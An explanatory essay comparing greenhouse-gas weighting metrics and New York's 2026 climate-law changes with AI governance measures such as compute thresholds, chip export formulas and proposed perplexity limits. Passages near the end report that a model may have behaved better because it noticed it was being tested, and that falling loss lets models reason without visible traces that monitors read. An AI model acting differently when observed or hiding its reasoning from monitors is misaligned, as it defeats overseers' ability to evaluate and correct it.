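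Brazil's preference fits its interests, but it may still be sincere. Countries that burn a lot of coal have just as much to gain from a high methane weight. GWP* would probably suit Brazil less than it suits Ireland or New Zealand, because Brazil's methane emissions were growing over the years that Rogelj and Schleussner compared.

For now, Brazil's second total has no legal effect, because GWP100 is still the only metric that the UN rules require.

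### New York's 2019 law

New York's Climate Leadership and Community Protection Act of 2019 required the state to cut its emissions to 40% below 1990 levels by 2030 and 85% below by 2050. According to Columbia Law School, three of its accounting rules were unusually strict. The law used GWP20. It counted emissions in other states from producing and moving the fossil fuels and electricity that New York imports. It also set limits on gross emissions, so the state could not subtract the CO2 that its forests absorb.

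In 2020 the state's environment department converted the percentages into limits of 245.87 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent for 2030 and 61.47 million for 2050. By the start of 2024 it also had to issue regulations to meet those limits. By the end of 2024 it had prepared a "cap-and-invest" programme, which would have charged polluters for their emissions and spent the money on cutting them. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, paused the programme in January 2025.

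Environmental groups sued, and in October 2025 a judge ordered the state to issue the regulations by 6 February 2026 or ask the legislature to change the law. The state appealed, which suspended the order, and Hochul sought the change as part of the budget. In March, scientists wrote to defend the accounting rules. The legislature passed the amendments on 26 May, two days before the appeal hearing, and Hochul signed them.

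The amended law uses GWP100 and no longer counts out-of-state emissions from imported fossil fuels. It still counts those from imported electricity, and its limits still apply to gross emissions. It also requires the department to report CO2 from biological sources separately, and Columbia expects this to mean that CO2 from burning such material will count as zero.

The 85% target for 2050 remains, but the department no longer has a clear duty to enforce the 40% cut by 2030. Instead, by the end of 2028 it must issue regulations aimed at a 60% cut by 2040, "to the maximum extent feasible and cost-effective".

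### How much of the change came from the weight

The state has published its 2023 emissions under its old rules and under the UN's reporting rules, which are close but not identical to the new ones. The 1990 totals below are calculated from the published percentage falls. All totals are in millions of tonnes of CO2-equivalent.

| | Old state rules | UN rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 total | 416 | 252 |
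| 2023 total | 354 | 191 |
| Fall since 1990 | 14.8% | 24% |
| Further cut needed to be 40% below 1990 | 30% | 21% |
| Further cut needed to be 60% below 1990 | 53% | 47% |
| Further cut needed to be 85% below 1990 | 82% | 80% |

The 2023 total falls by 46% without anyone emitting less. The new weight accounts for only part of that, because some emissions in other states are also no longer counted. A tonne of methane from a landfill in New York now counts as about 28 tonnes of CO2 instead of 84. A tonne that leaks in Pennsylvania from gas on its way to New York counts as zero instead of 84. The CO2 from drilling rigs and pipeline compressors in other states is also left out, which a change of weight could not have done. The two published totals do not show how much each change contributed.

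The percentages moved because the gap between the two sets of rules hardly changed while the UN total fell by 24%. In the table, the gap was about 164 million tonnes in 1990 and 163 million in 2023. The old rules added this large, nearly constant amount to both years' totals, which made the state's progress look slower. The new rules remove most of it, so every percentage target becomes easier to meet.

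### The governor's reasons and the critics'

Hochul called the amendments a "necessity", according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's summary, *New York’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Amends Climate Act and SEQRA*. She argued that the original deadlines would raise energy bills and that the Trump administration's hostility to wind and solar power had made them impossible to meet. In February 2026, the state's energy research agency had estimated that meeting the 2030 target through cap-and-invest would cost many households thousands of dollars a year.

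Kempe (2026), in *New York state gives up on its most ambitious climate targets*, reports that critics thought the agency had assumed an unrealistically high carbon price and had relied on cap-and-invest alone. Elizabeth Moran of Earthjustice, which represents the groups that sued, said that nothing required a programme with such "astronomical costs". These objections concern the deadline and the design of the programme, so they would apply under any methane weight.

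The main argument for the new accounting itself is that it makes New York easier to compare with other places. It brings the state's treatment of methane into line with that of 48 other states, according to *Budget adds funds for environmental work, along with climate law delay* (Tullis and Hughes, 2026). California, Maryland and New Jersey, though, all have 20-year rules of some kind. Leaving out leaks in Pennsylvania also avoids counting them twice if Pennsylvania counts them too. But New York still counts emissions from imported electricity, which could be counted twice in the same way.

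Peter Harckham, a Democrat who chairs the state senate's environment committee, told Tullis and Hughes that the methane change weakens the pressure to close some of the state's most polluting power plants. He linked those plants to higher asthma rates in nearby neighbourhoods. A high weight for methane had made gas plants look worse, which helped people who wanted them closed for reasons unrelated to warming, such as asthma.

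The old tonnage limits are the most urgent technical problem. Columbia Law School expects the department to update them. If the department kept them under the new accounting, the state's 2023 emissions of about 191 million tonnes would already be 55 million tonnes below the 2030 limit. The 2050 limit of 61.47 million tonnes would require a cut of about 76% from 1990 instead of the 85% in the law.

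## Value choices inside the measures used in AI rules and proposals

Laws on AI already contain weights and cut-offs, although lawmakers rarely call them that. The European Union and California count the arithmetic operations used to train an AI model and put extra duties on developers whose models exceed a cut-off. American export controls score chips by multiplying their speed by the length of the numbers they process. In November 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, proposed limiting AI with a different measure, based on how well models predict text. Its rival Anthropic soon pointed out what that measure leaves out.

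### What a training-compute threshold counts

Training compute is the number of operations used to train a model, usually given in FLOP (floating-point operations). Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, officials presume that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must test it for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26, according to a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

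These laws give every training operation a weight of one, whether the model is learning from chemistry papers or cookery blogs. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report a model if its training reached 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if they trained it mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. An operation used to train a biological model therefore counted a thousand times as much as one used to train any other model. This difference reflected a judgement about how much more dangerous biological models might be, although the order did not present it as a weight.

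Operations spent running a finished model have a weight of zero. This mattered less when the EU drafted its law. At the time, according to the research group Epoch AI in *three issues undermining compute based ai policies*, 90 to 99% of training compute went to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Since then, developers have relied more on later stages and on letting a model work through a problem at length before it answers. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that governments were writing rules around pretraining scale just as companies were turning to this kind of reasoning.

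Even a count limited to training requires a decision about which operations to include. For example, a developer can train a small model on text written by a large one, which passes on some of the large model's ability. The small model's total may or may not include the operations that produced the text. The EU law's preamble includes them, but Epoch AI finds that regulators' frameworks often miss them.

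The cut-off adds another choice, because the laws apply it to each model separately. A developer that trains five models with 9 × 10^25 operations each stays below California's threshold despite using 4.5 × 10^26 in total, while a developer that trains one model with 1.1 × 10^26 exceeds it. Applying the cut-off per model makes sense if the main danger comes from the most capable model, but less sense if it comes from the total amount of AI a company can build and use.

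The best argument for these thresholds, as for GWP100, is that people can calculate the measure easily and agree on the result. An official who knows how many chips a developer has, how fast they are and how long they will run can estimate the total computation before training ends. Small companies can see that they are exempt without testing their models. The EU also treats its number as a first filter. A developer can argue that a model above 10^25 poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below it as posing one, or change the threshold as technology advances.

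### The same threshold a year later

Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from each computing operation. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models that had taken different tests on a single scale of capability, and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level falls about sixfold a year. Epoch AI, whose *capabilities index* builds on the same framework, explains how researchers can compare the capability of leading models with the compute used to train them to estimate how much of the improvement came from more compute and how much from better software.

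If the sixfold rate holds, a fixed threshold changes its meaning quickly:

| Years from now | Operations needed to match a 10^26 run today | Operations needed today to match a 10^26 run in that year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^27 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 2.2 × 10^28 |

After one year, a developer could use a sixth of the operations to match a model that California covers today and stay well below the state's threshold. After about 15 months, a tenth would be enough, and the model would be below the EU's threshold too. By comparison, the IPCC raised methane's 100-year weight by a third in 18 years. The AI rate is an average across many tests and could be higher or lower for a particular skill, but even a threefold yearly gain would make a 10^26 threshold out of date within a few years.

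Under SB 53, a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations is not a "frontier model", however well it performs. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, and its chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year fell below that number, many of them far below. 机器之心 reports that these included models that advanced the state of the art. Kaplan added that a developer might be able to stay among the leaders without ever using more than 10^26 operations in one training run. Anthropic would still be covered by the law if it had trained even one model above the threshold.

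Since June 2026 Anthropic has asked lawmakers to lower the threshold for large developers from 10^26 to 10^25. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, that would offset about 15 months of progress. A lasting fix would need a schedule of falling thresholds. Lawmakers would first have to decide what the threshold is for, because 10^26 could serve either of two purposes when it was chosen but can't serve both a year later. If they want to catch every model able to do a certain kind of harm, the threshold should fall as fast as efficiency improves. If they want to supervise only the few most advanced developers, it should follow the amount of computing power those developers use, which could mean raising it.

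### The formula for controlling chip exports

The US Commerce Department restricts exports of advanced chips according to their "total processing performance", or TPP. The formula is:

TPP = 2 × multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions × length of the numbers in bits

The 2 is there because each step contains a multiplication and an addition. A chip's TPP is therefore its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits, and officials use the number format that gives the highest result. Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to process. The table uses the published speeds of three chips made by Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips:

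| Chip | Length of numbers | Trillion operations per second | TPP | Memory speed, terabytes per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 16 bits | 312 | 4,992 | 2.0 |
| H100 | 16 bits | 989 | 15,824 | 3.35 |
| H100 | 8 bits | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3.35 |
| H20 | 16 bits | 148 | 2,368 | 4.0 |

In October 2023 the department set its main limit at a TPP of 4,800, with a lower tier that starts at 2,400 for many chips. It also restricts chips with a high TPP per unit of area, so that buyers can't avoid the rule by combining many small chips.

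The formula gives an operation on 16-bit numbers twice the weight of one on 8-bit numbers. The H100 handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast, so its score is almost the same either way, and a manufacturer gains nothing by quoting a different format. But developers have learned to do much of their work with short numbers. If an 8-bit operation is nearly as useful for AI as a 16-bit one, the formula favours chips designed for short numbers, because it understates their usefulness. A chip that performs 640 trillion 8-bit operations per second and one that performs 80 trillion 64-bit operations, the kind used in scientific simulations, both score 5,120, although the first would be far more useful for most AI.

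TPP gives operations on shorter numbers less weight, but training thresholds, which American companies also face, count an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. Suppose a developer runs 20,000 H100s for 100 days at 40% of their top speed. With 16-bit numbers, this comes to about 6.8 × 10^25 operations, which is below California's threshold. With 8-bit numbers, it comes to 1.4 × 10^26, which is above it. The chips have the same TPP in both cases.

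TPP also gives memory a weight of zero. When a model writes an answer, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, so memory often limits its speed more than arithmetic does. Nvidia's H20, designed for Chinese customers after the 2023 rules, has only 15% of the H100's TPP, just under the lower tier, but its memory is about 20% faster. The formula thus restricted chips suited to running models less than chips suited to training them.

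American officials have since tried to correct this. In April 2025 they told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, based on the speed of the chip's memory and of its connections to other chips. In January 2026 the Commerce Department said it would consider applications to sell chips to China if their TPP was below 21,000 and their memory speed was below 6.5 terabytes per second. A chip has to meet both limits, so a manufacturer can't make up for fast memory by reducing TPP. Like New Zealand's separate targets for methane and CO2, separate limits avoid the need for an exchange rate, but officials still had to choose where to set each one.

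### Perplexity as a measure of capability

Counting operations or scoring chips measures what goes into a model. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, dated 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed measuring the model itself. He argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. He suggested that they agree on limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", and not cross them until people can better understand and monitor what AI does.

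To calculate perplexity, researchers give a model text it has not seen and record the probability, p, that it assigns to each piece of text that actually comes next. The average over N pieces is the loss:

Loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

Perplexity is e^loss, so a limit on one is also a limit on the other. If a model always gives the correct piece a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4 and its loss is 1.39. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a loss of 0. OpenAI published loss values, also called log-perplexity, of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and below 0.8 for its latest models. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, calls these perplexity scores, but perplexity can't be lower than 1.

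Pachocki had good reasons for choosing loss. It summarises a wide range of abilities in one number, and a model can't reach the top score as easily as on an ordinary test. Developers can also measure it straight after pretraining, before reinforcement learning makes the model better at carrying out tasks. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks such as writing code, and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward.

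On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea that companies should agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and loosen them as safety methods improve. They called perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ". But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

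### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and welcomed OpenAI's openness. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but saw three problems with using it as a limit.

First, loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. The next table compares four OpenAI models by loss and by their score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. The figures come from 机器之心's account of Kaplan's article.

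| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

If companies had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, they would have ruled out GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Similarly, in Anthropic's records, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had the same loss while their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

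A limit on loss therefore gives full weight to progress in pretraining and no weight to progress in reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much this might matter, using reasoning models with published parameters. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as among the best such models overall, with a range of 35 to 75%. If that also applied to the leading companies, a perplexity limit could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov was unsure that the result would apply to them, particularly if the limit left them with no other way to improve their models.

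Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily make its model's loss look worse than it is. It could change how it adjusts the model late in pretraining, or train the model partly for something other than predicting the next piece of text, and recover the lost ability later. The company would lose little by doing this, because customers don't pay for low loss. To look worse on a broad set of capability tests, it would have to sell a worse product or lie.

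Three researchers at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, give an extreme example of how to get around a perplexity limit in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026). A model that gave the letter Z a probability of zero would have infinite perplexity, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. A company might also have a legitimate reason to change how it trains models or divides up text, and it would then be unclear whether it was cheating.

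Comparing companies by loss is difficult even if they report it honestly. Anthropic's best released model has a loss of 0.237 and OpenAI's has 0.761, but each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, as Faisal notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026), so these figures do not show that Anthropic is ahead. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) suggests starting with changes within each company's own models. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could fairly easily build a shared set of test texts. That body would have to choose how much computer code, science and everyday writing to include, which is another choice of weights. This choice may not matter much, since Ivanov got similar results with code, web pages and mixed text.

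Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which might be less safe because badly designed rewards teach a model to chase high scores instead of doing what people want. As evidence, Kaplan compared four Claude models from the same generation. On a scale where lower is better, their scores for misaligned behaviour improved from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest, which had the strongest pretraining. Kaplan considers this preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the best at noticing that it was being tested and may have behaved better for that reason.

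OpenAI worries more about hidden reasoning. Companies now monitor models partly by reading the reasoning that models write out before they answer. As loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so monitors have less to read. Kaplan accepts this but expects better pretraining to improve the monitors too. Experiments could show which danger grows faster. Until they do, anyone who sets a limit on loss is assuming that hidden reasoning is the bigger problem.

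OpenAI's proposal was broader than the one Kaplan mostly argued against. Pachocki had called for limits based on other measurements as well, and had acknowledged that perplexity misses progress outside pretraining. Larsen and colleagues would support even a limit on perplexity alone, because it would slow development and companies could add other limits later. They are more concerned that companies would keep discovering better training methods that they could not fully use under the limit. If the limit were lifted or someone broke it, capabilities could jump almost to the level they would have reached without it.

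Kaplan would use loss as an early warning, together with a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. If each measure had its own limit, companies would not have to convert one into another. But the capability index already combines test results, and whoever chooses the tests decides how much coding counts compared with, for example, biology. On Anthropic's version of the index, its best released model scores 179.4 and OpenAI's scores 176.4, although Anthropic tested its own models under more favourable conditions. A limit of 178 would stop Anthropic first, so it is hard to dismiss Kaplan's preference for such an index as self-interest.

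### Two developers under three weights

None of these measures adds the compute used for training to the compute used for running models. If negotiators wanted to cap both in one total, they would need a weight for running compute, much as they need a weight for methane to compare a country with a lot of cattle to one with a lot of industry. In an invented example, developer A uses 90 units of compute for training and 10 for running models, while developer B uses 40 and 60. A unit is the same number of operations in either use.

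| Weight of running compute | A's total | B's total | Larger total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 92.5 | 55 | A |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | Equal |
| 3 | 120 | 220 | B |

A low weight on the compute used to run models would suit someone who thinks the danger lies in creating a more capable model, and that running an already-tested one adds little. Someone who fears millions of copies carrying out cyberattacks or doing AI research would want a higher weight. Researchers can measure how much better a model performs when it has more compute to run on, but not how one dangerous new model should count against a million copies of a familiar one.

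Suppose the two developers agree that neither may exceed a total of 100. With a weight of 0.25, B could raise its training compute from 40 units to 85, and A could add 7.5 units. With a weight of 3, B would have to cut its running compute from 60 units to 20, and A from 10 to about 3. Each developer could sincerely defend the weight that favors it on safety grounds.

They would also argue about what counts as running. Suppose B uses 20 of its 60 running units to have a model write practice problems for its next model. If officials counted those units as training, B's total would rise from 55 to 70 with a running weight of 0.25, but fall from 220 to 180 with a weight of 3. B's lawyers would therefore argue that the work is running under an agreement with the lower weight, but training under one with the higher weight.

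## Where the comparison between gases and AI holds and where it fails

No law yet adds the compute used to train a model to the compute used to run it, but some writers have proposed carbon-style markets for computing power. Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes that a regulator cap the compute available for high-stakes training runs and issue tradable permits for it. Each developer would need permits for its compute multiplied by a risk factor, which would be lower for developers whose safeguards did well in independent evaluations.

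That multiplier is a weight. If the regulator issues 300 permits and every developer has a multiplier of 1.5, the permits cover 200 units of compute. If safeguards bring the multiplier down to 1, the permits cover 300 units. The total danger stays the same only if the safeguards have made each unit a third less dangerous. Christoph prefers measuring compute to measuring capability because officials can count compute without subjective judgements, but whoever sets the multiplier still has to make those judgements.

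Christoph compares compute with carbon, not with a mixture of different gases, so extending the comparison to weighting AI risks is an inference from the two histories, not an established finding.

### Where the two resemble each other

GWP100 went from an illustration to a treaty rule in seven years. The AI threshold of 10^26 operations has already lasted longer than the executive order that introduced it. Six months after the order ended, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) reported that the number "has emerged as a standard", though one meant to rise over time. California then put it into law, although *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) had advised against using training compute alone, because the threshold might need very frequent updates and compute is a poor guide to risk. The report suggested that compute might work best as an easy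 first filter. The state did add a revenue test for the law's heaviest duties.

Baselines would cause the same trouble as they do for methane. If two developers used 90 and 10 units of compute last year and an agreement froze both at those levels, the larger one would keep nine times the allowance because it expanded earlier. An auction avoids this but favours whoever can pay most. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes such an auction in a scenario called "Plan A", in which countries cap their production of robots and compute and sell tradable permits to the highest bidder. The public would receive the revenue as a dividend. If a single cap covered both robots and compute, someone would have to decide how much compute counts as equal to one robot.

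Brazil and New York show how a different weight can shrink a total without any change in emissions. Lenient evaluators could shrink AI totals in the same way. If they lowered every multiplier from 1.5 to 1 without good reason, each developer's obligation would fall by a third without making anyone safer. There is less evidence that AI companies choose measures to suit themselves. Kaplan favours a capability index that would bind Anthropic first. But no binding total exists yet, and companies may be less willing to support measures that count against them once one does.

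### Models that nobody can recall

Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, the numbers that training produces (confusingly, also called weights), anyone can keep a copy, so the model resembles a long-lived gas. Access to a model that runs only on the developer's own servers is more like a short-lived gas, because the developer can cut it off at any time.

Suppose two models are equally dangerous at first, and the danger from both fades at the same rate as defences improve. One company withdraws its model after two years, while the other has published its model for good. Adding up the danger over time, as a GWP adds up forcing, gives these weights for the published model relative to the withdrawn one:

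| How fast the danger fades | 2-year horizon | 5-year horizon | 20-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every year | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Halves every ten years | 1.0 | 2.3 | 5.8 |

The choice of time horizon makes a large difference, as it does with methane. But scientists know methane's lifetime to within about 15%, and there is no comparable figure for how fast a model's danger fades. The danger might even grow for a while, as people adapt the model or buy faster chips to run it on.

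The comparison is also weaker in other ways. A second tonne of CO2 warms the planet about as much as the first, whereas a second copy of a published model adds little risk, because anyone could already download it. Withdrawing access to a model does not undo a cyberattack already carried out with it. A thief who copied the parameters from a company's servers could also turn withdrawable access into a permanent release overnight, whereas no gas's lifetime changes so suddenly. These differences are a fair reason to list published models separately, but they don't provide a way to calculate a weight for them.

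### No common scale of harm

Scientists who disagreed about GWP100 and GWP* could compare both with a climate model to see which one tracked the temperature. The harms AI might cause through cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of human control have no common unit. AI companies' own danger levels are not on a shared scale either. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each define their own capability thresholds.

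Having just two kinds of harm is enough to complicate a weight. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts gases that destroy the ozone layer, many of which also warm the planet. *The Montreal Protocol* (2019), an edition of its annexes, lists both weights for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in fridges and spray cans:

| Gas | Weight for ozone damage | GWP100 |
|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | 1.0 | 4,750 |
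| CFC-12 | 1.0 | 10,900 |
| CFC-113 | 0.8 | 6,130 |
| CFC-115 | 0.6 | 7,370 |

CFC-115 does the least damage to ozone but causes 55% more warming than CFC-11. An AI model could likewise be very useful to hackers but of little use to someone making a pathogen.

### A unit that changes within months

Methane's official weight rose by a third in the two decades between the Kyoto and Paris rules. Ho and colleagues estimated a sixfold yearly gain, and at that rate the value of an operation rises by a third in about two months.

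Differences in hardware make the unit even less stable. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* argues that operations per second are becoming an inconsistent measure as chip designs diverge, with some chips now built for one type of model. *Article II* of the draft treaty against artificial superintelligence from If Anyone Builds It would partly fix this by allowing operations to be counted as their 16-bit equivalents.

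Researchers already have a common unit for different AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* converts them into equivalents of one Nvidia chip, the H100. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), the H100 now brings in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue. An outdated reference can still work, since the ozone treaty still measures ozone-depleting substances against CFC-11, which countries have phased out. The problem is that one chip can have several conversion rates, depending on which aspect of performance is compared. Nvidia's H20, for example, is worth far less than an H100 by arithmetic speed but slightly more by memory speed.

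### Designing around the measure

AI developers can change almost everything about how they build a model, whereas a dairy farmer cannot change how long methane lasts in the atmosphere. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argued that compute thresholds were relatively hard to get around, because a developer who used less compute would generally end up with a weaker model. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models were trained below California's threshold, which weakens that argument.

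A chip can also meet a performance limit without reducing the total computing power a buyer can afford. IFP's *Assessing the impacts of exporting the NVIDIA B30A AI chip* (2025) reported that the B30A would deliver half the performance of Nvidia's best chip at half the price. A per-chip limit would count it as half as powerful, but a buyer could get the same total performance for the same money by buying twice as many. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) would close some gaps by counting all the compute a developer uses to produce a final system, including the compute for a large model used to train a smaller one. This catches developers who hide compute, but it doesn't account for those who have learned to get the same results with less.

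Chemical companies redesigned their products too. In 1987 scientists gave the refrigerant HFC-134a an ozone weight of zero, which was correct for ozone. The environmental campaign group EIA (2024) attributes the rapid growth of HFCs directly to the ozone treaty. HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments had to amend the treaty to restrict them. Scientists could at least measure how much each new gas warmed the planet. With AI, a new training method may change how dangerous a model is without changing the count of operations that regulators see.

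### Why the ozone weights caused less dispute

The ozone treaty adds gases together much as climate agreements do. Each gas has an ozone-depleting potential, which is the ozone a given mass of it destroys divided by the ozone the same mass of CFC-11 destroys.

Scientists supplied a table of weights at the talks in Geneva in April 1987 and marked several as preliminary. UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987) records little argument over the values. Governments argued instead about which gases to control, how far to cut them, and whether to limit production or use. The United States wanted one weighted freeze that included halons, which were used in fire extinguishers, while the European Community's offer covered only CFC-11 and CFC-12. Leaving a gas off the list gives it a weight of zero, so the dispute over which gases to control was partly a dispute about weights.

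Dividing the gases into groups probably helped the Montreal Protocol succeed. The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex A* puts five CFCs, with weights from 0.6 to 1, in one group and three halons, with weights from 3 to 10, in another. Daniel, Solomon and colleagues (2012) explain in *Limitations of single-basket trading* that countries could trade cuts within a group but not between groups. They conclude that a single basket for all the gases could have put the treaty's early success at risk.

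In the 1987 figures, halons made up about 1% of the listed production by mass but 12% of the weighted total. The treaty gives halon-1301 a weight of 10, while later scientific estimates listed in OzonAction's *Ozone Depleting Potential (ODP) of Refrigerants* (2016) range from 12 to 16. If halons and CFCs had been in one group, a country that cut a tonne of halon-1301 could have kept 10 tonnes of CFC-11 at a weight of 10, or 16 tonnes at a weight of 16. Because the treaty put them in separate groups, an error in halon-1301's weight could not affect the CFC cuts.

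Another common explanation is that these substances were all headed for near-zero use. Weights matter less as emissions approach zero, since zero tonnes count as zero under any weight, and Daniel and colleagues found that fast phase-outs leave less ambiguity than slow ones. But the timing doesn't quite fit. UNEP's *Seventh Revised Draft Protocol* (1987), from July, already had the weights in its formula, yet it planned cuts of only 20% and then 50%, with elimination as a possible later step. Falkner (2005) describes the 1987 deal as partial and credits later developments with making it a means of eliminating the gases. UNEP's director had proposed in April 1987 a phase-out by 2000, so some negotiators may have expected one. Still, near-zero use better explains why governments later left the weights alone than why they first accepted them.

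The weights for ozone-depleting gases could also have led to a dispute about time horizons. In *Ozone Depletion and Chlorine Loading Potentials*, Pyle, Wuebbles and colleagues pointed out that the usual weights cover a gas's whole lifetime. They found that over shorter periods, many halons and the replacement gases called HCFCs could do two to five times the harm their weights implied. For the replacements, this difference may not have been worth disputing, because HCFC-22 has a weight of 0.055, and even five times that is only about a quarter of CFC-11's weight. Replacing a tonne of CFC-11 with a tonne of HCFC-22 therefore helped the ozone layer over either period, whereas the choice between coal and LNG can depend on the time horizon.

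Sunstein (2011), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, offers a broader explanation: the United States accepted the ozone treaty and rejected Kyoto because the perceived costs and benefits were so different. If cutting a gas is cheap, its weight is less worth arguing about. His explanation is compatible with the groups also having an effect, and the sources do not show which mattered more. An AI agreement could copy the groups, but it could expect near-zero use only for activities it meant to ban.

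### Options for an AI agreement

Negotiators could start by reporting training compute, running compute and capability tests separately. The IPCC increasingly does the same for gases, adding a CO2-equivalent total only as a supplement. The economist Scott Barrett went further and recommended separate but linked agreements for individual gases and sectors, each enforced in the way that suits it. He thought the Kyoto Protocol had made enforcement harder by putting everything in one agreement to save money. If AI limits were separate, however, developers could relabel work, such as writing practice problems for the next model, to count it under whichever limit they had not reached.

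It would also help to state the goal before choosing the weight. IPCC scientists told climate negotiators that the GWP "was not designed with a particular policy goal in mind" and that other metrics might suit specific goals better. AI proposals have different goals too. Christoph wants permits to reduce risk, while *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) is concerned with the environmental impact of computing and with academics and small companies that can't afford it. A harmless model that uses a lot of electricity would deserve a low weight under Christoph's scheme and a high one under Bornstein and Bedi's. However, governments sometimes agree on a number because they don't have to agree on its purpose. If the Paris negotiators had needed to choose between 1.5°C and 2°C first, they might not have reached an agreement.

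A third option is to publish every party's total under several weights before anyone chooses one. The ozone talks are a partial precedent. Before the Geneva meeting, modellers from different groups ran the same nine scenarios, and their results were so similar that UNEP's director said scientific disagreement was no longer an excuse for inaction. Those results concerned the ozone layer, however, whereas a table of national totals would show each government which weight to fight for. Large countries and companies would work this out privately anyway, so publication would mostly help smaller parties, which might otherwise accept a weight without knowing how much it would disadvantage them.

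Setting the rules for updates in advance seems essential when the unit changes so fast, but the ozone treaty shows that having rules may not be enough. The *Montreal Protocol* lets governments adjust the ozone weights after scientific assessments, and the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2016) extends this to GWPs. The Foreign Service Journal (2010) called the treaty's ability to take in new information perhaps its greatest strength. Yet in 2016 governments were still using the 1987 weights for CFCs and halons, although the estimate for CFC-12 had fallen from 1 to 0.73.

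The treaty's reviews are four years apart. If the capability that developers get from an operation grew sixfold a year, it would grow about 1,300-fold between reviews. An automatic yearly adjustment would be faster, but whoever measured the gain would in effect set the limit. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, Carnegie Endowment, 2025) proposes regulating large developers as companies instead of regulating particular models, which would avoid much of this problem. The paper warns that giving a regulator the power to keep updating criteria for models may prove difficult.

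### Is an imperfect number better than none?

Christoph accepts that "compute is not harm" and that developers might split training runs to stay below a threshold, but argues that "imperfect pricing still outperforms no pricing at all". Bank regulators already tolerate similar problems when they require capital in proportion to risk. Christoph also cites the European Union's carbon market, which issued too many permits at first. The emissions it covers have now fallen by about 47%.

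That market began with CO2 alone, so its success provides little evidence about weights. More relevant evidence comes from the IPCC, which judged in 2007 that a policy using GWPs to cover several gases was very likely better than one covering only CO2, despite the GWP's known faults. The cost studies support that judgment.

For AI, a rough weight may well be an improvement if the alternative is to leave running compute out of an agreement. But a bad weight could make things worse if negotiators could agree on separate limits instead. In the invented example of two developers, a single limit with a low weight on running compute let developer B more than double its training compute. A separate limit on training would have prevented that.
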